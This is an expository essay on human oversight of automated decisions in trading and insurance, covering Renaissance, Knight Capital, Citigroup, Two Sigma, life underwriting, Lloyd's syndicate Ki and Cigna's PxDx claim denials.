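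Monitoring is harder when nobody knows why the software trades as it does. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* drew on 213 interviews to compare systems that follow rules written by people with systems that learn their own rules from data. Borch found that firms using certain kinds of learning system had little insight into how or why it produced its rules, and that the risks changed most when markets changed dramatically. A person watching such a system can see its profits and losses, but may not be able to tell a clever trade from a malfunction. Borch and Min's *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* studied one trading firm's efforts to explain its neural network's predictions.

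Executives still decide whether the models keep running, even at highly automated funds. In *Trading Beyond Understanding*, Borch asks how to make sense of economic action when human judgement is no longer central to it.

### When funds overrule their models

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs the Medallion fund, which trades mostly by computer. In August 2007, as mortgage defaults rose, several large quantitative funds lost heavily and had to sell. Teitelbaum (2007), in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, reported that many of these funds used similar models and had bought the same investments, so they were trying to sell at the same time as buyers disappeared.

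Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. According to a Bloomberg article quoted in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016), Renaissance's executives feared that the fund would be wiped out and were about to start selling when the market rebounded. Medallion ended August up 3.9% and the year up 85.9%. The article concluded that the executives had learned not to interfere with the models.

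One near miss is weak evidence for that conclusion. The executives had been ready to overrule the models, and the market happened to recover first. The fund traded with borrowed money and might not have survived if prices had moved against it for another week. Reporters are also less likely to ask about the methods of funds that trusted their models and collapsed.

An earlier episode at the same firm suggests the opposite. By April 1989 Medallion had lost about 30% from its peak, using models developed by another mathematician, James Ax. Ax said his models allowed for a fall of that size and wanted to keep trading. Simons wanted to stop and find out what was wrong. Both men consulted lawyers, then Simons "pulled rank" and Ax left. As Teitelbaum recounts, a small team spent six months overhauling the system, and in 1990 the fund gained 55.9% after fees. Nobody can know how Ax's models would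 have done if Simons had kept using them unchanged.

In both episodes the executives decided whether to trade and how much to risk, but didn't reconsider individual trades. Simons rarely used his authority and left the choice of trades to a model, but he clearly had authority in 1989, when the fund changed course because of him. A per-trade override rate would not measure this authority at all.

Stopping can also harm the rest of the market. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to Limn's *Cool Trading*, many participants quickly left the market as prices fell, including many of the algorithms that normally stand ready to trade, and trading seized up. A firm that withdraws protects itself, but if many withdraw together, hardly anyone is left to buy. An off switch lets staff control only their own firm's trading.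 *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises regulators for often assuming that they can trace a market-wide problem to a fault in a single firm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software went wrong and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

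The faulty program was a router, which took in parent orders and sent child orders to the exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician had to install the new code on eight servers but missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

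From 8:01 on the morning of August 1, a Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, but nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts or told staff to treat them that way, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that it had finished. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

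Senior staff noticed almost immediately that their main monitoring screen showed a large volume of positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. The screen didn't display limits, so the person watching had to know them. It sent no automatic alerts, and when trading was heavy it ran late and gave inaccurate figures. It also wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

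Even someone who knew the limit would have struggled to know what to do. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They made the problem worse when they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

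People at Knight were watching and had the authority to intervene, but one intervention increased the damage. They needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the router, as the SEC pointed out. An automatic limit would have been even faster. Knight already had one in another trading group, where it shut down some strategies when losses grew too large.

### What Knight's chief executive signed

Under an SEC rule adopted in 2010, the chief executive of a broker with direct access to the market must certify every year that its risk controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, about five months before the failure. The SEC found it defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, not that its controls did comply.

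The wording was a drafting mistake. The chief executive didn't notice it and believed the document certified compliance. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements with a similar mistake, and they also believed that Knight complied.

Correcting the sentence would probably have changed nothing, because the chief executive would have signed the correct version too. The problem was in the reviews the chief executive relied on. Knight's compliance staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Some employees thought certain review procedures required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that the controls existed. Staff were still adding important systems to the written description when the chief executive signed, knowing that revisions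 were pending.

The certification seems to have been a formality, at least for the router, which would have traded in much the same way without it. The rule behind it was still useful because it made Knight carry out a review, and a better review could have found the gap. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular problem but didn't examine more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders.

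### A $58 million order at Citigroup

Knight's software malfunctioned and people failed to stop it. On May 2, 2022, a person at Citigroup's London trading business made a mistake, while most of the software there worked as its designers expected.

Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

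A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader planned to offset part of the bank's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

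The trader then checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the $58 million sale the trader intended. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them. A diligent person could have made this error, because without a real price the field only repeated the number the trader had typed.

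At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

Forcing traders to scroll through the warnings might have helped, but less than one would expect. The soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million had worked, but because the system lacked a price, the warning showed only that the value could not be found. More useful warnings flagged single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which made no sense in a basket meant to be worth $58 million, but someone still had to find them and realize that the order was wrong.

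After the hard blocks had removed 58 orders, the trader had one more chance to stop the trade. A box headed "Final Trade Confirmation" correctly showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
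| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Left running until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only about $1.4 billion of shares were sold, in large part because of the automatic controls and in part because the trader had chosen a method that spread the sales over the rest of the day. If the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once, there would have been much less time to notice the mistake. Even so, an index of European shares excluding Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

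The staff monitoring the orders didn't catch the error. The team that normally did this work had handed it over to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't escalate them. When the market dropped, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. Another monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled, then waited four hours before following up.

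The trader who had clicked through two warnings was also the first to notice that something was wrong. At 9:07 the trader opened a different screen to check the bank's overall position, which was a number the trader could compare with the expected exposure of about $1.075 billion to a rise in shares. Instead, the bank had sold $800 million more than it owned, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10.

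### Who chose the blocks

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the order before it left the trader's system. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by the time of the incident. Citigroup did not add one in London until eleven days after the error.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from where it was when the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, which was sensible when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, but they had not reviewed it since, and 15% became the normal setting. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

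Citigroup can't replace all its soft blocks with hard ones, however. If a trader means to sell $58 million of shares but types an extra zero, the resulting $580 million basket is far below the $4 billion limit, so a person probably has to notice the mistake. A $500 million limit would catch it but also stop any genuine basket above that size, and the client's business that morning created an exposure of more than $1 billion. Traders who handle large orders are therefore likely to see warnings about valid trades. If 499 out of 500 warnings are unnecessary, a trader who clicks through them will nearly always be right.

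The regulators treated this mainly as the firm's failure. The FCA fined it about £27.8 million and the PRA about £33.9 million. The PRA said traders could easily click through the pop-ups, and it had been raising concerns about the firm's trading controls since 2018. In June of that year, Citigroup's own auditors tested 19 controls at the business the desk belonged to. Sixteen were manual, and the auditors said the problems they found were partly due to relying too much on controls that reduced only some of the risk. The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff identified during the period.

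### Who could change the models at Two Sigma

Knight and Citigroup lost control of orders, while the dispute at Two Sigma, a large quantitative fund manager in New York, is about who controlled the models.

Two Sigma's researchers built models to forecast how securities would perform, and the firm approved each model before releasing it. But the parameters of some models were stored in a database that many employees could change. In early 2025 the SEC found that the firm had waited four years to address this weakness after staff raised it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) dates the vulnerabilities to between early 2019 and late 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected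 funds and accounts.

In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the complaint, the changes made the models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, although Wu had presented them as producing new forecasts.

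A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. Suppose, to simplify, that a fund averages the forecasts of ten models. If someone secretly makes one model copy another, that forecast counts for a fifth of the average instead of a tenth, and the fund bets more on it than intended. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its strategies, and that this cost some clients at least $165 million.

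Federal prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering on the same day. According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Wu allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, then made more changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm found out. The alleged motive was pay, which rose from $2.8 million for 2021 to about $23 million for 2022.

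In a December 2023 court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses, blamed "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions" at Two Sigma, and said researchers there commonly changed their own models without approval. Wu reportedly returned to China in 2023. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reported in late September that Wu was still at large and that prosecutors wanted to seize Wu's Manhattan apartment. The charges are allegations that have not been tested at trial.

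If the allegations are true, whoever could edit the parameters, rather than the people who had approved the models, had real authority over what those models did. Even a careful approval may have applied to a version that was no longer running. Wu allegedly altered the formula itself, rather than the facts going into it, as the loan officers at the European bank had done.

Wu's defence also affects how much Two Sigma's approval of models meant. If researchers routinely changed models after release, approval was close to a formality for many more than fourteen models. If they mostly left released models alone, approval worked until somebody chose to get around it. The SEC's finding about the database shows that many people could have made such changes, but not how many did. Two Sigma also kept the power to withdraw a model or dismiss its author, but on the SEC's account it didn't know for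 nearly two years that it had reason to.

### What these firms had in common

At all three firms, people checked something slightly different from what reached the market. Knight had controls on the orders that entered its router, but nothing to compare them with the orders that came out. The Citigroup trader checked a value that the system had calculated without a price. Staff at Two Sigma approved models whose parameters could change the next day. The Citigroup case doesn't fit perfectly, because the last confirmation box showed the right number and the trader accepted it anyway.

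Managers at all three had also received earlier warnings. People made the most important decisions well before the trading errors: how a limit would work, who could edit a database, or whether to copy a safeguard from another office. Many of these were decisions to change nothing, so a record of approvals would not show them.

Three notorious failures are a poor guide to how often such checks fail, because regulators don't publish a notice when a trader reads a warning and cancels the order.

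Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, draw on documents, 189 interviews with people in the markets and fieldwork at one trading firm. They think automated markets are prone to large accidents because each step quickly sets off the next and the parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Knight's attempted repair is an example. But they argue that trading firms can reduce some of the risk by borrowing practices from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with few accidents.

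The interviews can't establish how often people on ordinary desks prevent losses. A fairer test would compare trading in the same market with and without people. The New York Stock Exchange made that comparison possible when it temporarily closed its trading floor in 2020.

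## What became of the insurance underwriter's judgement?

An insurance underwriter decides whether to insure someone, at what price and on what terms. A person with a heart condition might pay double, and a house by a river might get a policy that doesn't cover floods. American life insurers started turning this judgement into arithmetic decades before lenders had credit scorecards, yet an underwriter still looks at most applications for ordinary life policies.

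### How a life insurer turned health into a number

In 1890 Oscar Rogers, a doctor at the insurer New York Life, began a long study of the company's past policies. According to Brown's *The Association of Life Insurance Medical Directors of America* (1989), by 1896 he could put a value on many borderline applicants, and New York Life cautiously began to insure people with health problems. Around 1919 Rogers and the actuary Arthur Hunter published the method in a paper that E+S Rück (2016), a company that insures other insurers, still describes as influential.

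In this numerical method, the average applicant a company accepts has a value of 100%. A fact that raises the risk of death adds points called debits, and a favourable fact earns credits. The total determines the applicant's class. Fulks (2023), in *Debits, Credits and Flats*, gives a modern scale, which includes these steps:

| Total debits | Expected deaths compared with standard | Class |
|---|---|---|
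| 0 | 100% | Standard |
| 50 | 150% | Table 2 |
| 100 | 200% | Table 4 |
| 200 | 300% | Table 8 |
| 400 | 500% | Table 16 |

Suppose Carl is 45 and wants a $100,000 policy. He gets 75 debits for being overweight, 50 for a heart murmur, and 25 credits because his parents lived into their nineties (these points are invented but plausible). His total of 100 debits puts him in Table 4. If three in every 1,000 standard applicants his age die in a year, the insurer expects six in every 1,000 people like Carl to die. By Fulks' rule of thumb, each extra death per 1,000 people costs about $1 for every $1,000 of insurance, so Carl should pay about $300 a year more than a standard applicant.

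Adding up points can mislead if one condition makes another worse. Rogers and Hunter allowed for this where the evidence was clear, so debits of 75 and 50 might become 150 instead of 125. Webster (1959), in *Selection of Risks*, explains that even many credits could not cancel a serious debit. On Fair Isaac's scorecard, Ann could make up for a bad entry in her credit report with points from elsewhere, but long-lived parents would not have helped Carl much if he had serious heart disease.

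Carl's total was used to set a price, whereas a lender's cut-off score determined only whether an applicant was accepted. In the 1950s, most American life insurers would consider people with up to five or six times the normal risk of death. The calculation therefore let insurers accept people they might otherwise have turned away.

### What the manual left to people

By then the underwriter's main tool was a manual that listed illnesses and other hazards with the debits for each. Most of its users were "lay underwriters", trained staff who were not doctors. Webster reports that they handled even the most complicated cases, sometimes without consulting the company's medical director.

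The medical director usually helped to write the manual, along with an actuary and an underwriter. So although doctors lost some of their say over individual applicants, they gained influence over how the company treated all of them. They seem to have resisted the change, since Bouk's *How Our Days Became Numbered* describes debates inside insurers that set doctors against actuaries and agents. The lay underwriters clearly gained, because the manual let them do work that had needed a doctor.

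The manual was also less scientific than it looked. Some conditions had no statistics behind them, so their debits were educated guesses, which looked the same on the page as debits based on thousands of deaths.

Some cases needed judgement before anyone could use the manual. Webster describes a 50-year-old applicant whose right leg, foot and hand had become slightly awkward. One clinic leaned towards Parkinson's disease but couldn't exclude a brain tumour. Another doubted both and suggested that the odd results of his brain wave test might date from birth. If he had a tumour, the insurer should refuse him. If he had Parkinson's, it might accept him at a very high price. If the second clinic was right, he was probably a standard risk. The medical director and the underwriter had to decide which diagnosis to believe.

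Underwriters also decided when to ask for more information. In another of Webster's examples, a farm labourer mentions that he once went for a check-up. Farm labourers didn't usually have check-ups, so an underwriter might write to his doctor to find out why he went. An underwriter who only added up debits would have missed this clue, because a check-up isn't an illness.

### How software came to choose the underwriter's cases

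In the 1980s and 1990s insurers began to turn parts of their manuals into computer rules. A simple rule might approve any non-smoker under 40 who wants less than $250,000 and reports no illness, and send everyone else to an underwriter. Such a program needs no new medical knowledge, but its referral rule determines which cases a person sees. InsuranceNewsNet's *More Life Insurers Using Automated Underwriting* describes a study by LIMRA, an industry research group, which found that insurers' systems ranged from full automation to rules combined with an underwriter's review.

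For more than a decade, American life insurers have also offered accelerated underwriting, which lets some applicants skip the medical exam and the blood and urine tests. The insurer instead checks records such as prescriptions, driving history and medical claims. One universal source is MIB, which grew out of an exchange of coded health information that Rogers oversaw from 1902 to 1932. Many insurers now use predictive models as well as rules, and E+S Rück notes that these models build on the old idea of debits and credits.

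An application can skip the tests and still go to an underwriter. The *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), by Gen Re, another reinsurer, covers 30 American life insurers. About 12% of the applications they processed in 2024 qualified for a fully automated decision. Another 47% qualified for an accelerated route that still involved an underwriter, and 41% went through traditional underwriting.

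The reinsurer Munich Re surveyed 27 insurers for its *2024 AUW Survey Results*. On average, they accepted 11% of applicants through accelerated underwriting with no human review, and they predicted that software alone would underwrite 49% of their life insurance business by 2030. That would be a sharp change, because the overall share of applicants who skipped medical tests had barely moved since 2020.

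Munich Re suggests several reasons for the plateau. Insurers now offer accelerated underwriting on larger policies, up to an average maximum of $2.5 million, and they are more careful with these. Some may also hold the numbers down deliberately, because applicants can lie more easily if nobody tests their blood. Finally, as insurers buy more medical data, they discover more health problems, which can disqualify applicants who would once have passed and create more work for underwriters, at least for a while.

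Both surveys leave out simpler policies that ask only a few health questions. Gen Re describes the decisions on these as automatic, so the share of all life insurance decisions made without an underwriter is probably higher than 12%. Some of the approvals underwriters do give may also be formalities, but the published results do not include how often underwriters changed the software's recommendations.

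### Checking the software on a random sample

An underwriter can't correct a decision she never sees. Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 applications, and its referral rule sends 400 to her and lets the software approve the other 600. Twenty applicants have hidden a serious illness, 12 of them among the 400 and 8 among the 600. Even a perfect underwriter would catch only 12, and the insurer couldn't detect the other 8 from her override rate.

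Insurers use random holdouts to find them. They pick some applicants who would have skipped the tests, put them through the full process anyway, and compare the two results. In Gen Re's survey, 59% of the insurers did this, and holdouts averaged about 9% of applications. Other checks include getting a doctor's records after the policy starts.

Insurers use the comparison to estimate what they call mortality slippage, the extra deaths they should expect from waiving the tests. Suppose the software would have put 100 holdouts in the standard class, but the full process shows that five of them belong in Table 8, where expected deaths are 300% of standard. Expected deaths for the group are then (95 × 100% + 5 × 300%) ÷ 100 = 110% of standard, so slippage is 10%. About two-thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey estimated theirs at between 6% and 15%.

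Insurers know that the faster process leads to mistakes, and most include the cost in their prices. In return, the median time to a decision falls from 22 days to 7. When Gen Re asked insurers for the three main goals of their underwriting programmes, 52% included issuing policies faster and only 17% included making consistent decisions, which for Webster had been the whole aim of the numerical method.

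Holdouts are a much better check than a signature on every file, because they can reveal errors in cases that nobody would otherwise examine. But they need a large number of applications. In the example above, a 9% sample of the 600 approvals would cover 54 people and find, on average, less than one of the eight hidden illnesses. An insurer with 20,000 applications a year would find about 14, which is enough to estimate the overall cost but not to learn much about any particular disease.

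The comparison also can't show whether an underwriter who saw only the software's data would have done any better than the software, because a holdout gets both an underwriter and a blood test. An insurer could find out by giving underwriters the same files without the test results. A sample of approved applicants also leaves out anyone the software wrongly refused, and some programmes in Munich Re's survey automatically decline anyone who doesn't meet their requirements.

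### Why property insurers can't check as easily

Life insurers can learn from millions of deaths, but a property insurer may have no past claims from the worst hurricane that could hit a town. Property insurers and reinsurers therefore use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible years of storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage to each building.

For instance, a model might simulate next year 10,000 times for a warehouse on the coast. If a storm causes $4 million of damage in 100 of those simulations, the average loss is $40,000 a year. The insurer must charge at least that, plus its expenses and something for the risk of a very bad year. It also has to consider its other policies, because if it already insures 50 warehouses nearby, the same storm could damage them all, much as a recession could hit all the loans in a CDO.

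An underwriter may have a good reason to depart from the model, such as knowing that the owner has just replaced the roof or that the flood barrier is in poor repair. But it is very hard to find out whether she was right. Suppose the model puts the chance of a damaging storm at 1% a year and she thinks it is 2%. The chance of ten years without a storm is about 90% if the model is right and 82% if she is, so ten years without one would barely help to show which is right. The car lender needed three years to discover its underwriters' mistakes, and a property insurer could easily need several decades. A random holdout can't solve this problem, because a property insurer has no equivalent of a blood test and would still have to wait for storms.

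This gives a property underwriter a stronger case for using her own judgement than a life underwriter has with a routine file. It also makes it easier for her to make a mistake, or to lower the price slightly to win a customer, without anyone being able to prove it.

### The active underwriter at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure ships, buildings and other large risks. Its *Underwriting Byelaw* (2003) requires the firm that manages a syndicate to appoint an individual as active underwriter, unless the syndicate has stopped taking new business. Lloyd's defines the active underwriter as the person with "principal authority to accept risks" for the syndicate's members. Under the definition, that person must also be at the syndicate's desk in the market, called the "underwriting box", or be treated by the governing council as being there.

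Syndicate 1618 must have an active underwriter too, although an algorithm produces its quotes. Ki, the company behind it, appointed Helen Rios to the job in March 2026, subject to regulatory approval (Jain 2026, *Ki adds Helen Rios as Active Underwriter for Syndicate 1618*). In its results, Ki (2026) reported that the syndicate took in $905.5 million of premiums in 2025. The algorithm responds to brokers within seconds (Ki, *Algorithmic underwriting*), so Rios can't be approving each quote.

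Much of the judgement about individual risks comes from outside Ki. When several syndicates share a large risk at Lloyd's, one leads by negotiating the price and terms with the broker, and the others follow by taking a share. Ki only follows. It guarantees brokers a share of any risk that a syndicate on its approved list has already joined, and its algorithm calculates the size of that share. Brit, the insurer that originally owned Ki's syndicate, is an approved lead for every type of business Ki takes, according to Insurance Business' *Ki posts major profit jump in first year as standalone insurer*. An underwriter at Brit may therefore decide, in effect, whether Ki insures a risk.

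Ki's own staff decide how much freedom the algorithm has. Ki says on the Lloyd's website that it gives the algorithm less room to vary the size of a share on new business, where there is less data. Other staff watch the whole collection of policies and can change the limits.

Rios's position resembles that of Jim Simons at Renaissance, who left individual trades to a model but could stop it. If she can narrow the limits or withdraw from a type of business, she has real authority over what the syndicate insures. Ki promises expert oversight but gives no figures on how often staff use these controls, so an outsider can't tell how much difference that authority makes.

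Dan Hearsum, then Ki's managing director, argued that the algorithm posed no threat to lead underwriters, according to Insurance Insider's *Digital syndicate Ki poses ‘no threat’ to lead underwriting*. It may even strengthen them, because more money now follows each of their decisions. But the possibility that a follower will refuse gives the lead a reason to set a sensible price, and a guaranteed share removes some of that pressure. Ki could still take a smaller share, or drop a careless lead from its list. Like Ki, investors who relied on bond ratings had to decide whose judgement to trust before they looked at a particular case.

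### Did underwriters gain?

The industry argues that underwriters lose the dull work and keep the interesting work. In *Inside the Study*, Mohammed, Rengachary and Chittal (2026) drew on more than 400 written responses from a session at an underwriters' conference. They expect underwriters to have "a sharper role, not a smaller one", making fewer but more important decisions. Software would take the routine cases, while people would handle the exceptions and oversee the models.

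The history of the numerical method partly supports this. Medical directors gave up routine cases, but they helped write the manual, kept the hardest diagnoses and remained important. But the routine cases went to lay underwriters, who gained skill and status by handling them, whereas software that approves routine applications doesn't train anyone.

Writing the rules also takes only a few people, since one set can serve a whole company, so most of the underwriters who lose routine cases can't move on to that work. For the underwriters who remain, the referral rule matters as much as their own decisions. If they can't change it, someone else decides which of the company's mistakes they have a chance to catch.

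Mohammed and colleagues think the loss of skill may be the most important effect of AI on the profession. Many of the responses expressed a fear that automation would succeed and take over the tasks on which new underwriters learn. The farm labourer's check-up shows why this is plausible. An underwriter recognises an odd file because she has read many ordinary ones, and if she sees only the exceptions, she may lose her sense of what is normal.

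A shortage of underwriters could make this worse. Lisay reports in *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* that insurance executives worry about finding enough skilled staff, and some insurers told Munich Re that they expect more automation partly because the supply of underwriters is shrinking. If insurers respond by automating the routine work, they will train fewer people, and the shortage will give them a reason to automate more.

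Random holdouts could also help with this. They give an insurer a steady supply of ordinary applications with full medical evidence, and a trainee could decide each one before seeing what the software or an experienced underwriter had concluded. The insurer would also learn how good its trainees were, which it can't do if they see only cases so difficult that experienced underwriters disagree about them.

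## How did insurers' doctors come to sign denials without opening the file?

Once a health insurer has accepted a customer, it must separately decide which of that customer's medical bills to pay. In many American states, a doctor who works for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. According to the records, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

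### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works roughly like this:

1. A doctor treats a patient, then sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and groups it with others.
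4. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signs the whole batch electronically.
5. The patient gets a letter with the medical director's signature.

One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these letters. He had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary.

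Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed the system with his team. Ordinarily, a nurse screened a doubtful claim and a medical director then reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna spent less by paying for a cheap test than by going through the process to deny it.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the files. In a presentation that year, it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If an ordinary refusal cost $200, refusing those claims the old way would have cost about $3.6 million. The refusals were therefore worthwhile only if nobody spent much time on them, which PxDx made possible.

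British branch managers had assessed loans themselves before scoring arrived, but nobody at Cigna had been judging the nerve tests. Cigna had approved them automatically. Under PxDx, they were approved for some diagnoses and denied for the rest, and a doctor had to sign the denials.

### What 1.2 seconds means

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months. Cigna sent its monthly spreadsheet of medical directors' output to a little over 70 doctors, so five-minute reviews would have taken up roughly all their working time.

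Some doctors also handled far more claims than others. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused about 60,000 claims in one month. That is 20 hours of work at the average speed, or 5,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". He thought manual review would be an administrative hassle that added to the cost of medicine. The signature was therefore very probably a formality, because the same claims would have been denied without it, although the published figures do not show whether doctors ever pulled a claim out of a batch. Whoever wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses held the real authority, much like whoever wrote the underwriting manual at a life insurer.

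### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and later published a detailed reply. According to Cigna, PxDx is simple sorting technology that doesn't involve AI or algorithms. It applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening, which are medically necessary only for certain diagnoses. Vitamin D tests have more than 200 acceptable diagnosis codes.

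Cigna also argues that PxDx mostly speeds up payment. It automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the system, and the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims. If the 94% rate held in the two months ProPublica examined, 300,000 refusals would mean that about 5 million claims went through PxDx and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay.

The refusals come after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. If the treating doctor's office used the wrong diagnosis code, it can resubmit the claim with the right one and get paid automatically. A doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a refused test. Cigna adds that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, similarly refuses mismatched claims, without offering the treating doctor a conversation with a medical director. It says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose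 plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

Much of this is persuasive. If a plan covers chemical peels only for certain conditions and the bill lists none of them, a doctor who spent five minutes on the file would usually be wasting time. The number of refusals also seems less alarming next to millions of automatic payments.

Cigna's reply is weaker on how doctors signed the denials. It says medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Its comparison with Medicare is also disputed. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system stops payment on wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject them on medical grounds, which is the kind of rejection that required a doctor.

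Van Terheyden's case suggests that opening the file isn't always enough, though. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it was justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so 300,000 refusals would produce about 15,000 appeals. Cigna could check the refusals that nobody appeals by picking some at random, getting the medical records and asking an outside doctor to decide, as life insurers do with random holdouts. In its reply, Cigna did not estimate how many refusals would be upheld.

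### Four minutes for a treatment request

PxDx handled claims for cheap tests that patients had already received. Cigna's doctors also decided in advance whether to approve expensive drugs and operations. This is called prior authorization, and a refusal can keep a patient from getting treatment. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who had reviewed such cases for Cigna since 2005.

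Nurses prepared the cases and could approve payment but not refuse it. If a nurse recommended a refusal, Day had to decide. She said some colleagues kept up their numbers by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, which people at Cigna called "click and close".

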